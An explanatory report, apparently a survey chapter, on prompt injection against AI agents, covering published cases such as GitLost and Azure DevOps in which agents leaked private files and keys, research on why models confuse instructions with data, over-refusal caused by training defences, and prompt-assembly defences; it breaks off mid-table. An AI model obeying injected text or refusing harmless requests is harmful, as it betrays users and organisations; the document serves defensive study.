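Copilot's filter protected one process but not two others. Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code Action, a more general Anthropic tool that runs Claude inside GitHub workflows. Claude ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which Anthropic had removed the secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. In a laboratory test, Microsoft used a prompt injection disguised as a compliance review to make Claude read its API key with this tool. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and by 5 May Anthropic had released a version that blocked access to the sensitive files.

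*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a vulnerability in Microsoft's software for connecting AI assistants to Azure DevOps, its service for managing code. An attacker with access to a single project could hide instructions in an HTML comment in a pull request's description. The web page didn't display the comment, but the connecting software passed it to the assistant. When a colleague asked the assistant to review the pull request, the assistant used that person's permissions to open another project, copied confidential pages from its wiki, and posted them where the attacker could read them. The assistant acted as what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

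Microsoft already used Spotlighting to mark untrusted text from wikis and pipelines (automated build jobs), but not in the tool that returned pull request descriptions. The second audit step would have revealed the omission if the auditor had checked each field, not just whether the product used Spotlighting. Microsoft acknowledged the report. Extending Spotlighting to descriptions would make the protection consistent, but the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues suggest that it would not stop a determined attacker.

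The developers of all three products had foreseen the danger and built a protection against it, but they applied it to only some routes. In the fourth step, the list should therefore state what each tool can read, not just that the agent runs in a sandbox, because an attacker needs only one tool that can reach the secret.

### Plain requests

*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes a test by the security company Noma of an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a product that lets teams describe a workflow in ordinary prose for an AI agent to carry out. The attack needed neither a forged marker nor hidden text. When an issue was assigned, the workflow read its title and body and posted a comment in reply. The workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

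Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. The issue included a question about the contents of a file in a private repository. After an automatic rule assigned the issue, the agent fetched the file and posted its contents publicly. GitHub had safeguards against such a leak, but when the researchers added one linking word, the model rephrased its answer instead of refusing. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the instructions as concealed, but they were in the visible text of the issue.

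The sales executive was a false identity but not strictly a forged comment, because the issue didn't claim to come from the developer, the user or the platform. It resembles the note from a warehouse colleague suggested in the previous section as a test for the shop. It is also harder to separate from legitimate text than a forged role marker, because people write issues to ask for things and this agent's job was to respond to them. InfoQ quotes a reader who argues that prompt injection is unavoidable in such a system because the user's input "is intended as instruction". The agent could reasonably act on some of what a stranger wrote, but it had no reliable way to tell which requests the stranger had no right to make.

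The boundary between private and public repositories failed because the workflow's permissions crossed it, leaving only the model's judgement to keep the private file private. It is debatable whether the flaw lies in GitHub's product or in the way a customer set it up. Noma calls it a vulnerability in the product, but an agent with access to only the public repository would have had no private file to leak. Noma proposed adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added one when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* appeared, and did not respond to questions from The Register.

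The attack also had a close precedent in May 2025, when Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner placed plain instructions in a public issue and led an agent connected to GitHub to reveal information about its user from private repositories.

The six published attacks divide as follows:

| Case | Where the text entered | False claim about its source | Hidden from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Probably, an imitated delimiter | No |
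| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Yes, a false trust label | No |
| Copilot Agent | Issue body | None reported | Yes |
| Azure DevOps | Pull request description | None reported | Yes |
| GitLost | Issue body | Yes, a sales executive | No |
| GitHub agent, 2025 | Issue body | None reported | No |

Only the first two attacks imitated the structure of a prompt, so a filter that removed every forged delimiter and label would not have stopped the other four. Showing HTML comments to reviewers would have exposed only the two hidden attacks. Six cases are too few to estimate how common each kind is, especially since researchers choose what to test and publish.

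### The same fault without a model

A stranger's comment can do similar damage in a workflow that uses no AI. If a workflow pastes each new comment into a shell script (a list of commands for the machine to run), the machine runs any part of the comment that has the form of a command. The Register reported a campaign of this kind on 29 October 2026. Rulestack's *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI* reports that the campaign targeted 61 repositories, which were not necessarily breached.

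An auditor can find this fault with the same steps, by following the comment to a script instead of a prompt. The developer can then fix it by passing the comment to the script as a separate value, as with a prepared statement, and a correctly written script will treat that value only as text. No equivalent change to a prompt gives the same assurance.

Code scanning can automate part of the audit. It traces data through a program's source code from where it enters to where the program uses it, and GitHub announced a version for AI applications in October 2026. This method suits cases like Claude Code Security Review, where a few lines of code placed the title directly in the prompt. It is less useful in cases like GitLost, where the workflow was written in prose and the agent decided while running which files to fetch. Source code also doesn't show what a web page hides from a reviewer or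 which keys an organisation has given to a workflow, so a person still has to complete the third and fourth steps.

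## Why the same weakness appears in model after model

Forged comments and delimiters have worked on models from many different companies. Researchers have put forward four explanations. Instructions and data share one token sequence, and nothing in it enforces a difference in privilege between them. Developers train models to follow instructions, largely regardless of where the instructions appear. Training against attacks can teach models crude shortcuts, such as distrusting whatever comes last. Developers also use similar formats and training methods, so their models can share the same gaps. All four explanations may be true at once. Better training could close a gap left by earlier training, but it can only reduce a problem that comes from the shared sequence.

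### One sequence without enforced privilege

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributed the weakness to the token sequence itself in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database executes commands and compares values in separate operations, so a prepared statement can keep them apart. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. Role markers influence the prediction, but no component of the model stops a sentence in a tool message from having the effect of a sentence in a user message.

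A model could still learn to respect the markers, but this is difficult partly because the same sentence can be an instruction in one conversation and data in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email asking when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is data. If the user wants the assistant to answer them, the question calls for a reply, unless a higher-ranking rule forbids sharing the date. Similarly, the customer's request for a new kettle by Friday is a fact to report in a summary, but a task to consider if the agent handles replies.

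The shared sequence makes prompt injection possible in every model that uses one. Because these models all have it, the sequence can't explain why some follow injected instructions far more often than others.

### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a formal measure of the problem. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then add a short extra task x, called a probe, to one input or the other and compare the results:

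```
separation = average over (s, d, x) of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )
```

The plus sign means joining two pieces of text, and D measures how much two probability distributions over outputs differ. If a model simply joined its two inputs, moving the probe would change nothing and the score would be zero. A model that never followed instructions in its data would usually respond differently depending on where the probe was, and so get a high score.

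Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs and some providers don't reveal output probabilities. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear by chance. In one example, the model has to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the paragraph.

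The practical score starts from the probes that the model answers when they are in the instruction. It is the share of those that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data. A separate utility score gives the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instruction. The test set, SEP, has 9,160 examples. These are the results, in percent, for seven of the nine models:

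| Model | Separation, ordinary prompt | Separation, best prompt | Separation, after fine-tuning | Utility, ordinary prompt | Utility, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | Not tested | 83.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | Not tested | 79.2 | Not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 30.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.9 | 56.9 | 96.4 | 46.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
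| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 69.2 |

With an ordinary prompt, Phi-3-mini answered about 87 percent of the harmless questions placed in its input data, counting only those it was able to answer. The questions contained no forged markers, so a model can confuse instructions with data even when nobody is attacking it.

The scores for ordinary prompts probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers put the instruction in the system message and the data in the user message, and developers train chat models to answer users. When the prompt explained which part was data, GPT-4's score rose from 20.8 to 95.3 percent, and its utility also rose. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had helped to generate the test. It still answered hundreds of probes that it had explicit instructions to ignore.

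Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the desired behaviour, raised every open model's separation score above 93 percent, but average utility fell from 67.8 to 50.0 percent, and Llama-2 could barely do the probe tasks afterwards. A model that reads a single token sequence can therefore get a high separation score, but in these experiments a high score usually came with lower utility. Zverev and colleagues conclude that larger models and more training data are unlikely to solve the problem, and that a solution will probably need changes to the architecture. They tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so this prediction needs checking against newer ones.

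### Training to follow instructions

Zverev and colleagues partly blame this weakness on instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests rather than just continue text. A chat model has to follow requests in both system and user messages, so this training does little to teach it to ignore a request because of where it appears.

Some of Zverev and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-4 separated instructions from data less well than GPT-3.5, Gemma-7B less well than Gemma-2B, and Llama-3 less well than Llama-2. Perez and Ribeiro saw a similar pattern in 2022, when the most capable version of GPT-3 was the easiest to hijack. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once and complete only the main one, while stronger models do both. If so, some of the older models' apparent resistance was only a lack of ability. Gemma-2B had the highest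 separation score with an ordinary prompt and also the lowest utility.

This evidence is indirect, since models in the same family differ in size, training data and much else. A better test would score the same model before and after instruction tuning.

### Shortcuts learned from attack examples

Developers can train a model to resist injections by showing it examples of attacks and rewarding it for ignoring them. This is meant to teach the instruction hierarchy, the rule that system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool output. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, point out that a model could pass the usual tests without learning this rule. The hostile text always sits in the low-ranking role in both training and testing, so a model can do as well by recognising what attacks look like as by checking which role the text came from.

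The researchers distinguished between these possibilities by changing where the hostile text appeared. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of the instruction hierarchy, then gave it system messages that restricted what it could help with, such as one telling a finance assistant not to recommend particular investments. They put an order to drop the restrictions in either the user's message or the system message. A model that tracks roles should give the order more weight when it appears in the system message.

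The fine-tuned model refused the user's request 99.8 percent of the time when the order came from the user and 99.2 percent when it came from the system. For the original model, the rates were 100 percent and 74 percent. Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to roles, even though its purpose was to teach them. Refusing is defensible when a system message contradicts itself, so the 99.2 percent rate isn't necessarily an error. But the near-identical rates suggest that the fine-tuned model was reacting to the order's wording.

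Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it couldn't memorise attacks. Each user message could be read as data or as a request. For example, the system message might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user message might ask what would happen if humans lived forever. The correct response is to classify the question. This training raised the model's resistance to one set of attacks from 10 to 90 percent, but its resistance to two others reached only 33 percent.

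When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whichever role they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data mostly removed this shortcut and raised resistance on the two harder sets to 96 and 72 percent.

The retrained model also often obeyed the user's attack if a few general sentences about being a helpful assistant came before the main instruction. In a simplified test, these sentences cut its accuracy from 100 percent to below 50 percent. They did much less harm when they came after the main instruction. Wang and colleagues found a similar decline when they inserted empty tokens, and when they changed only the numbers that mark each token's position. The model was treating the text nearest the start as privileged, instead of the text inside the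 system markers.

Developers often open a system message with general remarks, such as notes on tone for the kitchenware shop, so this shortcut could matter in practice. Training the delimiter tokens helped very little. Wang and colleagues could reduce reliance on each shortcut by adding examples, but they expect this approach to become an endless search for new shortcuts.

Shortcuts can also make a model refuse harmless text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested Llama 3 and Mistral with two training-based defences. One was StruQ, and the other was SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore an injected instruction. The researchers put two harmless questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. These are the refusal rates, in percent, for general-knowledge questions:

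| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | None | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

When a prompt contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ was less likely to answer each successive one. Attack examples in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, and the models seem to have learned to reject late requests in general. A customer who asks the shop two questions in one email might get an answer to only the first.

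The evidence for the paper's other two shortcuts is weaker. Li and colleagues say that words common in attacks raised refusals of harmless prompts by 40 to 50 percentage points, both in trained models and in external filters that screen the input. Their table shows rises of that size for only two filters. On the prompts with these words, the trained models' refusal rates ranged from about 3 points below the undefended model's rate to 12 points above it.

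Removing the words lowered the refusal rate of one of those filters, ProtectAI, from 53.9 to 23.8 percent. The other filter, LakeraGuard, dropped only from 58.5 to 47.7 percent, so most of its refusals had some other cause. The researchers also attribute lower accuracy on science and mathematics questions to unfamiliar topics, but they didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, and general damage from the training could also explain it.

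These experiments show that a defence can score well on known attacks by learning a much cruder cue than who wrote each piece of text. They measured refusals of harmless text, so they don't give the success rate of any attack.

### Shared formats and shared gaps

If several developers leave the same case out of their training data, their models may all handle it badly. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) found such an omission in training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The paper divides a task into goals, such as summarising a paper, and constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. Both sets had examples of constraints conflicting with each other or with goals, but no examples of two goals conflicting directly. Injected instructions often create this kind of conflict by asking for a completely different task.

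The researchers wrote 9,544 such examples from 99 simple text-processing instructions. In a typical example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's message asks it to change the capitalization of the system message. The model should put the user's message inside tags and not act on the request it contains. This teaches the model to treat lower-ranking text as material to work on, even when that text is an instruction.

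Conflict resistance is a model's performance with a conflicting instruction divided by its performance without one. Across four benchmarks, some with injections in tool results, training on the new examples raised average conflict resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. Adding the new examples to part of NVIDIA's data raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points, respectively, compared with NVIDIA's data alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points in every case.

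Two developers had therefore missed the same useful kind of example, and that omission caused some of the weakness. The researchers didn't test adaptive attacks, so the improvement might shrink against a determined attacker. They also used small models, and a larger model might learn the rule from less varied examples.

The evidence on shared formats is more limited. Chang and colleagues found that borrowed templates worked better the more they resembled a model's own, which suggests that similar formats help an attack work across models. The finding doesn't show that the formats cause the weakness, and a model with a unique format would still be open to attacks in ordinary prose.

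### Role probes and role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, examines a model's internals, whereas the experiments so far use its output to infer what it has learned. The paper's main claim is that models identify the source of a text mostly from how it sounds, so text that sounds like the user gains the user's authority.

To test this, the researchers built role probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate each token's role from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for that token. The probes in SEP, by contrast, are extra questions. Training a role probe on ordinary conversations would not work, because real user messages both have user tags and sound like user messages, and the classifier could learn either feature.

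The researchers avoided this by using neutral passages from the web, such as the name of a barbecue class. They put each passage inside five different tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and the tag for the model's private reasoning. The words were identical each time, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. For any new token, the classifier gives a probability for each role, and the researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness".

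The researchers then tried the probes on real conversations. In a chat about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the probe assigned an average probability of 85 percent that the model's reasoning text was reasoning. This hardly changed when they removed every tag (83 percent) or put the whole conversation inside user tags (85 percent). The probe had learned only the effect of tags, so the style of the text must have produced the same internal signal without them.

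The test closest to indirect prompt injection used 200 real conversations and four models. The researchers put user-style text first in user tags and then in tool tags. If the tags determined the role, Userness should have fallen to about zero in the tool tags.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Probability of the tool role in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
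| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The probes still assigned text inside tool tags a 76 to 88 percent probability of being the user's. Changing the tag lowered this probability, called Userness, by only 3 to 12 points.

To test whether this confusion predicts successful attacks, the researchers gave an agent a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets. The page contained a command to send the file to an outside address. They wrote 212 framings for this command, some of which explicitly said that it came from the user or another source, and sampled 1,000 attempts. They measured the Userness of the command without its framing. The success rate rose almost steadily from 2 percent in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness to 70 percent in the group with the highest.

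Framings that named the user made up 24 percent of all framings but all of the top 5 percent by Userness. Even among these, higher Userness was associated with more successful attacks, so the probe measured more than whether a framing named the user. In a separate test, models also gave text that imitated their own reasoning more authority than its tags did, and rewriting the text in a neutral style removed most of the effect.

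Ye and colleagues describe how people using GPT-3 in 2020 typed the speaker's name before each line to get a useful reply, which worked because the model had seen dialogues in its training text. Providers later replaced the typed names with tags that their software adds, but models still learn from text that contains dialogues. The tag may therefore be only one of several cues that a user is speaking, which could explain why a plain statement about the source also works.

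Role confusion could also explain Wang and colleagues' result about the start of the text. The probes rated later tokens as less likely to belong to the system role, and adding system tags made no difference. This confusion can also occur without an attacker: Ye and colleagues mention reports of Claude writing text that sounded like a user's command and later acting on it as if the user had given it.

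The study probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the strongest closed models may represent roles differently. The probes are also linear, so they can detect a role only if it corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations. Ye and colleagues found that linear probes separated the user and assistant roles well in every model they tested, but separated the reasoning role well less often.

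High Userness might also partly reflect how much the text looks like a request to carry out, because user tags normally introduce requests. A command on a web page would then score highly even if the model correctly registered, elsewhere in its activations, that the text came from a tool. The probe's five probabilities add up to 100 percent, so they can't be high for both user and tool. Rewording the framing changed both Userness and the success rate, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

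### Misreading the source or disobeying the hierarchy

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* argues that models fail because they misperceive roles, but other researchers have found models that seem to have the right information and still follow the wrong instruction. The cause affects which defence to choose. Clearer markers could help a model that misreads the source of a text, while a model that reads the source correctly but ignores the ranking of sources needs stronger training on that ranking.

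Kariyappa and Suh tested Gemma-4-31B with a system message that required answers in English and a later user message that asked for French. With one harmless exchange between the two messages, the model answered in English 61.7 percent of the time. With eight exchanges, it never did. Yet when asked whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, the same model was almost always right, so it had the information but didn't use it when writing its answer.

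They also read the written reasoning of three models to find where each failure began. A model could overlook an instruction, resolve a conflict between instructions wrongly, or make the right decision and then fail to follow it. In one case, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in its answer. This third kind of failure accounted for most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors in the safety tests, while Qwen3.6-35B's came mainly from resolving conflicts wrongly. In tests of rules about format and wording, that was also the main cause of Qwen3.6-35B's errors in short conversations, but in longer ones it increasingly overlooked the instruction. Their category for wrongly resolved conflicts covers both mistaking the source and applying the wrong ranking, so these results can't fully settle the dispute. A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete record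 of how it reached its answer.

An attempted fix gives further evidence. Kariyappa and Suh used a second run of the same model to check the input for conflicts and insert a warning when it found one. Against an attacker who revised failed attempts, this reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45 percent. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded across the models they tested, the check had found the conflict and warned the model.

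*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when system and user instructions conflict. The researchers used 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10 percent of conflicts. Before the model wrote anything, a classifier reading its activations predicted which instruction it would follow with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent when predicting from the type of conflict and its wording style. By changing the activations directly, the researchers got the model to follow the system message 53 percent of the time on four of the pairs, up from 13 percent.

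This classifier predicts which requirement the model will follow, not what the model has encoded about the source, so its accuracy is compatible with either view. Another of their measurements is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B followed the first of two conflicting requirements 29 percentage points less often when that requirement was in the system message than when both were in the user's message. The model appears to have distinguished the roles but given more weight to the wrong one, although splitting the text into two messages also changed its layout. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) similarly found that models detected conflicts between system and user instructions internally but didn't resolve them consistently.

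Both sides may be right about different situations. The experiments that point to disobedience mostly used genuine system and user messages. The role probes tested text whose style contradicted its tag, which is much closer to a forged comment or turn. Misreading is the better-supported explanation for forgeries, especially as Edelman and colleagues found that models gave wrong answers when asked directly whether such text had come from a tool. It is less convincing for a case like GitLost, where the agent could have correctly identified the request as coming from a public issue and still treated it as reasonable to answer.

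### An inherent flaw or a training gap

David C argues that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because training, filters and markers all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore advises against using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

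The main evidence on the other side is that models differ widely. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests of eight models, the share of conflicts in which a model followed the system message ranged from 10 to 96 percent. Every model followed the same requirements at least 94 percent of the time when there was no conflict, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the range. The Handlebars study found similarly large differences in resistance to forged role markers. All these models process a single token sequence, so much of the variation must come from training, size or other aspects of their design.

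Larger models sometimes give the system message more weight. In the Gemma 4 family, putting a requirement there had almost no effect on the smallest model, but raised obedience by 19 points on a larger one and by 45 points on the largest. Zverev and colleagues saw the opposite trend in older models and predicted that scale won't help. The Gemma 4 results weaken that prediction, though they come from conflicting instructions about formatting and style, not from attacks on an agent.

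David C also concludes too quickly that a distinction that isn't built in is difficult to add. Neural networks learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, including the difference between languages. The fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't by itself show that it can't learn to treat tool output as data.

These points support the view that training can make attacks much rarer, but they don't show that it can stop them. A prepared statement works against every possible input, while a trained model has only been tested on some and may fail on others. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, for example, defeated defences that had excellent scores on static tests.

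How often the flaw appears depends heavily on training, and the omission that Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues found shows that developers still had simple improvements to make in late 2026. But training seems unable to guarantee that the flaw never appears, because in the present design a learned response to markers is the only thing separating instructions from data.

A different architecture could mark every token as instruction or data in a way an attacker's text can't alter. That would remove the uncertainty about where a sentence came from, but the model would still have to decide what to do with it. For example, when a shop's agent has permission to answer emails, a customer's request for a new kettle is correctly marked as data, but the agent is still supposed to act on it.

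## Assembling the prompt: escaping, control tokens and marking of data

Few developers can change a model's architecture, but all of them decide how their program builds the model's input. They choose a role for the untrusted text, control how the tokenizer (the software that turns text into tokens) encodes it, and can rewrite or mark it before it reaches the model.

### Message roles

Many programs fill a template with the developer's rules, the task and the outside text, then send it all as one user message. The rules then have the same rank as the outside text, so training on the instruction hierarchy can't help the model choose between them. The kitchenware shop's developer should put the rules in a system message and keep the customer's email out of that message.

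The best place for the email depends partly on the provider. OpenAI advises developers to pass untrusted text in user messages rather than developer messages. Anthropic recommends putting third-party text only in tool results, never in the system prompt or ordinary user text, because it has trained Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results.

The tool role also looks like the better choice for fetched text on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool messages no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates it. It treats quoted text in a user message the same way, so a developer who has to put the email there should quote it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match the document.

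Anthropic also suggests telling the model what the content is and where it came from, for example that it is the body of an email from an unknown sender. Developers should keep their own instructions out of tool results, because Anthropic warns that Claude may ignore instructions placed there or flag them as an injection.

### A control token and its spelling

A control token usually has a spelling, the string of characters that stands for it in a chat template. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows that a tokenizer can encode this string in two ways. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the marker that opens the assistant's turn can become the single reserved token 32001, or six ordinary tokens that spell out the same characters. Willison relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared turning untrusted text into reserved tokens to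 a SQL injection vulnerability.

The safe method resembles a prepared statement. The program writes the control tokens as numbers and encodes the untrusted text separately, using a tokenizer that can't produce them:

```
[number that opens a tool message]
+ encode(email text, control tokens disabled)
+ [number that closes the message]
```

According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, the company's first tokenizer used ordinary text for its role markers, so any user could type one. Its later tokenizers use control tokens that exist only as numbers, so no text a user types can produce them.

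Developers who use a hosted model send text and can't choose how the provider encodes it. Ye and colleagues report that providers sanitise typed markers. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *What are the custom special tokens in tiktoken/token libraries?* says that the company's chat services don't convert typed markers into control tokens, but a forum post is not official documentation.

### Settings for an open-weight model

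Anyone who runs an open-weight model has to arrange this protection themselves. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documents the option `split_special_tokens`, which splits typed control tokens into ordinary ones and is off by default. The program should use it only for message content, because applying it to a finished prompt would also split the genuine markers.

Turning the option on is often not enough. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded open-weight models. By default, all of them turned typed markers into control tokens. In 99.6 percent of cases, the function that applies the chat template did so too, although Willison had hoped it would prevent this.

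With the option on, 56.6 percent of the tokenizers still converted at least one typed marker. The option covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations leave out the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Agents receive most of their untrusted text between tool markers. Zhan and colleagues found that tool markers were left out in 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models.

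In Yang and colleagues' audit, the option fully protected the tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI, but left 85 percent of Qwen's and 72 percent of DeepSeek's open to forgery. A developer can check a model by listing the control tokens its template produces, encoding the spelling of each as message content, and looking for reserved numbers in the result.

The template engine in llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models, can label each piece of the prompt by whether it came from user input. The server can then refuse to recognise control tokens in the pieces that came from users, regardless of which tokens a configuration declares special. The developer has to turn this on, and it breaks templates that build a control token from a supplied value, such as the name of a role.

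Yang and colleagues' method, nameless tokenization, processes message content with a second tokenizer that lacks the table linking control tokens to their spellings, so no string in that content can produce a control token. They tested 16,415 altered spellings of control tokens. With no defence, 27.3 percent produced a control token, compared with 5.1 percent under the Hugging Face option and none under nameless tokenization. On prompts without an attack, the method produced exactly the same tokens as the standard tokenizer.

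A model maker's design protects an application only if the serving software follows it. Yang and colleagues' experiments included Ministral-3-8B, a recent Mistral model whose standard tokenizer on Hugging Face turned typed markers into control tokens.

### Imitation without control tokens

If typed markers remain ordinary text, an attacker can't create a real turn boundary but can still imitate one. Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters on five open-weight models classifying text and answering questions.

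When the system message stated only the task, a plain injected instruction succeeded 62.4 percent of the time. Placing the same instruction in a forged user turn raised this to 99.9 percent with real control tokens and 92.8 percent with ordinary tokens. Misspelled markers reached 93.0 percent, so most of the increase came from text that only looked like a boundary.

The tokenizer mattered more when the system message also told the model to treat the user message as data and ignore any instructions in it. These are the attack success rates, in percent, with that warning:

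| Model | Plain order | Forged turn, control tokens | Forged turn, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 99.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all plain injected instructions but almost no forged turns that used real control tokens, so safe encoding removed a large part of the remaining risk. Safe encoding did not help on gpt-oss-20b, where almost every attack succeeded despite the warning.

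Safe encoding made one attack, the forged system turn, more successful. Without the warning, its average success rate was 46.9 percent with control tokens and 68.0 percent with ordinary tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the forged text staying inside the user's turn, which the model is about to answer. Leaving control tokens available would still be worse, because an attacker could then forge a user turn instead and succeed almost every time.

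Zhan and colleagues also tested an attacker who adapts to safe encoding. They tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers on each of four models. With the best spelling, the attack success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the rate without the defence. Safe encoding reliably stops attackers from forging the exact markers, but the model still has to distinguish imitations from real markers.

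### Deleting and rewriting markers

A program can instead search untrusted text for markers and delete or rewrite them. StruQ includes such a filter alongside its training. But filtering also alters legitimate text that contains markers, such as a log of earlier prompts that a programmer asks an assistant to examine.

Yang and colleagues measured this drawback with 200 tasks that asked a model to copy, identify, count or redact the markers in a block of text. With no defence, average accuracy was 8.5 percent, partly because a model that copies a control token can end its own reply. Accuracy was 2.2 percent when the program deleted the markers, 23.0 percent when it replaced them with placeholders, 24.1 percent when it used look-alike characters, and 59.9 percent with nameless tokenization. The difference would rarely matter for the shop, since customers don't write about chat templates, but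 it might matter for a coding assistant.

Removing characters that are more common reduces utility more. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested a filter that stripped effective imitations of the quotation marks, braces and brackets that structure JSON and web pages. Attack success rates fell to at most 3.0 percent on JSON and 26.7 percent on web pages. Utility without an attack also fell, from 81–85 percent to 68–72 percent on JSON and from at least 97.8 percent to 67–81 percent on web pages.

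Escaping keeps the characters but rewrites them in a form that has no special effect. Anthropic recommends placing third-party text in a JSON object, where escaping prevents a quotation mark in the text from ending the field. This is guaranteed only for software that parses JSON, and a language model may still respond to text that looks like a boundary. Edelman and colleagues found that their forged turns still worked on two leading models after JSON escaping.

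### HTML escaping in Handlebars

Some developers already use escaping without having chosen it for this purpose. Handlebars, a templating language for web pages, is also the default prompt format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications. When a slot in the template has two braces on each side, Handlebars escapes characters with a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets. With three braces on each side, it inserts the text unchanged.

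In June 2026, *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* tested whether this escaping also protects a prompt. The study compared six kinds of role marker and a seventh condition with no markers. The first step checked which markers survived escaping, without running a model. Escaping altered every XML, ChatML and Llama 3 marker, because these use angle brackets, but left Markdown headings and labels ending in a colon unchanged. Llama 2's format uses both angle and square brackets, and a third of its markers survived.

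The study then ran 5,760 trials on four models, for a total of $1.63. The 16 scenarios included summarising documents and sorting email. One attack told the model to abandon its task and print a specified word, and the other told it to reveal a secret from the developer's instructions. The study ran each combination of attack, marker and slot three times, along with some trials without an attack. The application's own prompt used the same kind of marker as the forgery.

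GPT-4o mini shows the effect most clearly, because it was vulnerable but didn't obey every attack. These are its results for the attack that told it to print a word:

| Kind of marker | Markers that survived escaping | Success, unescaped | Success, escaped |
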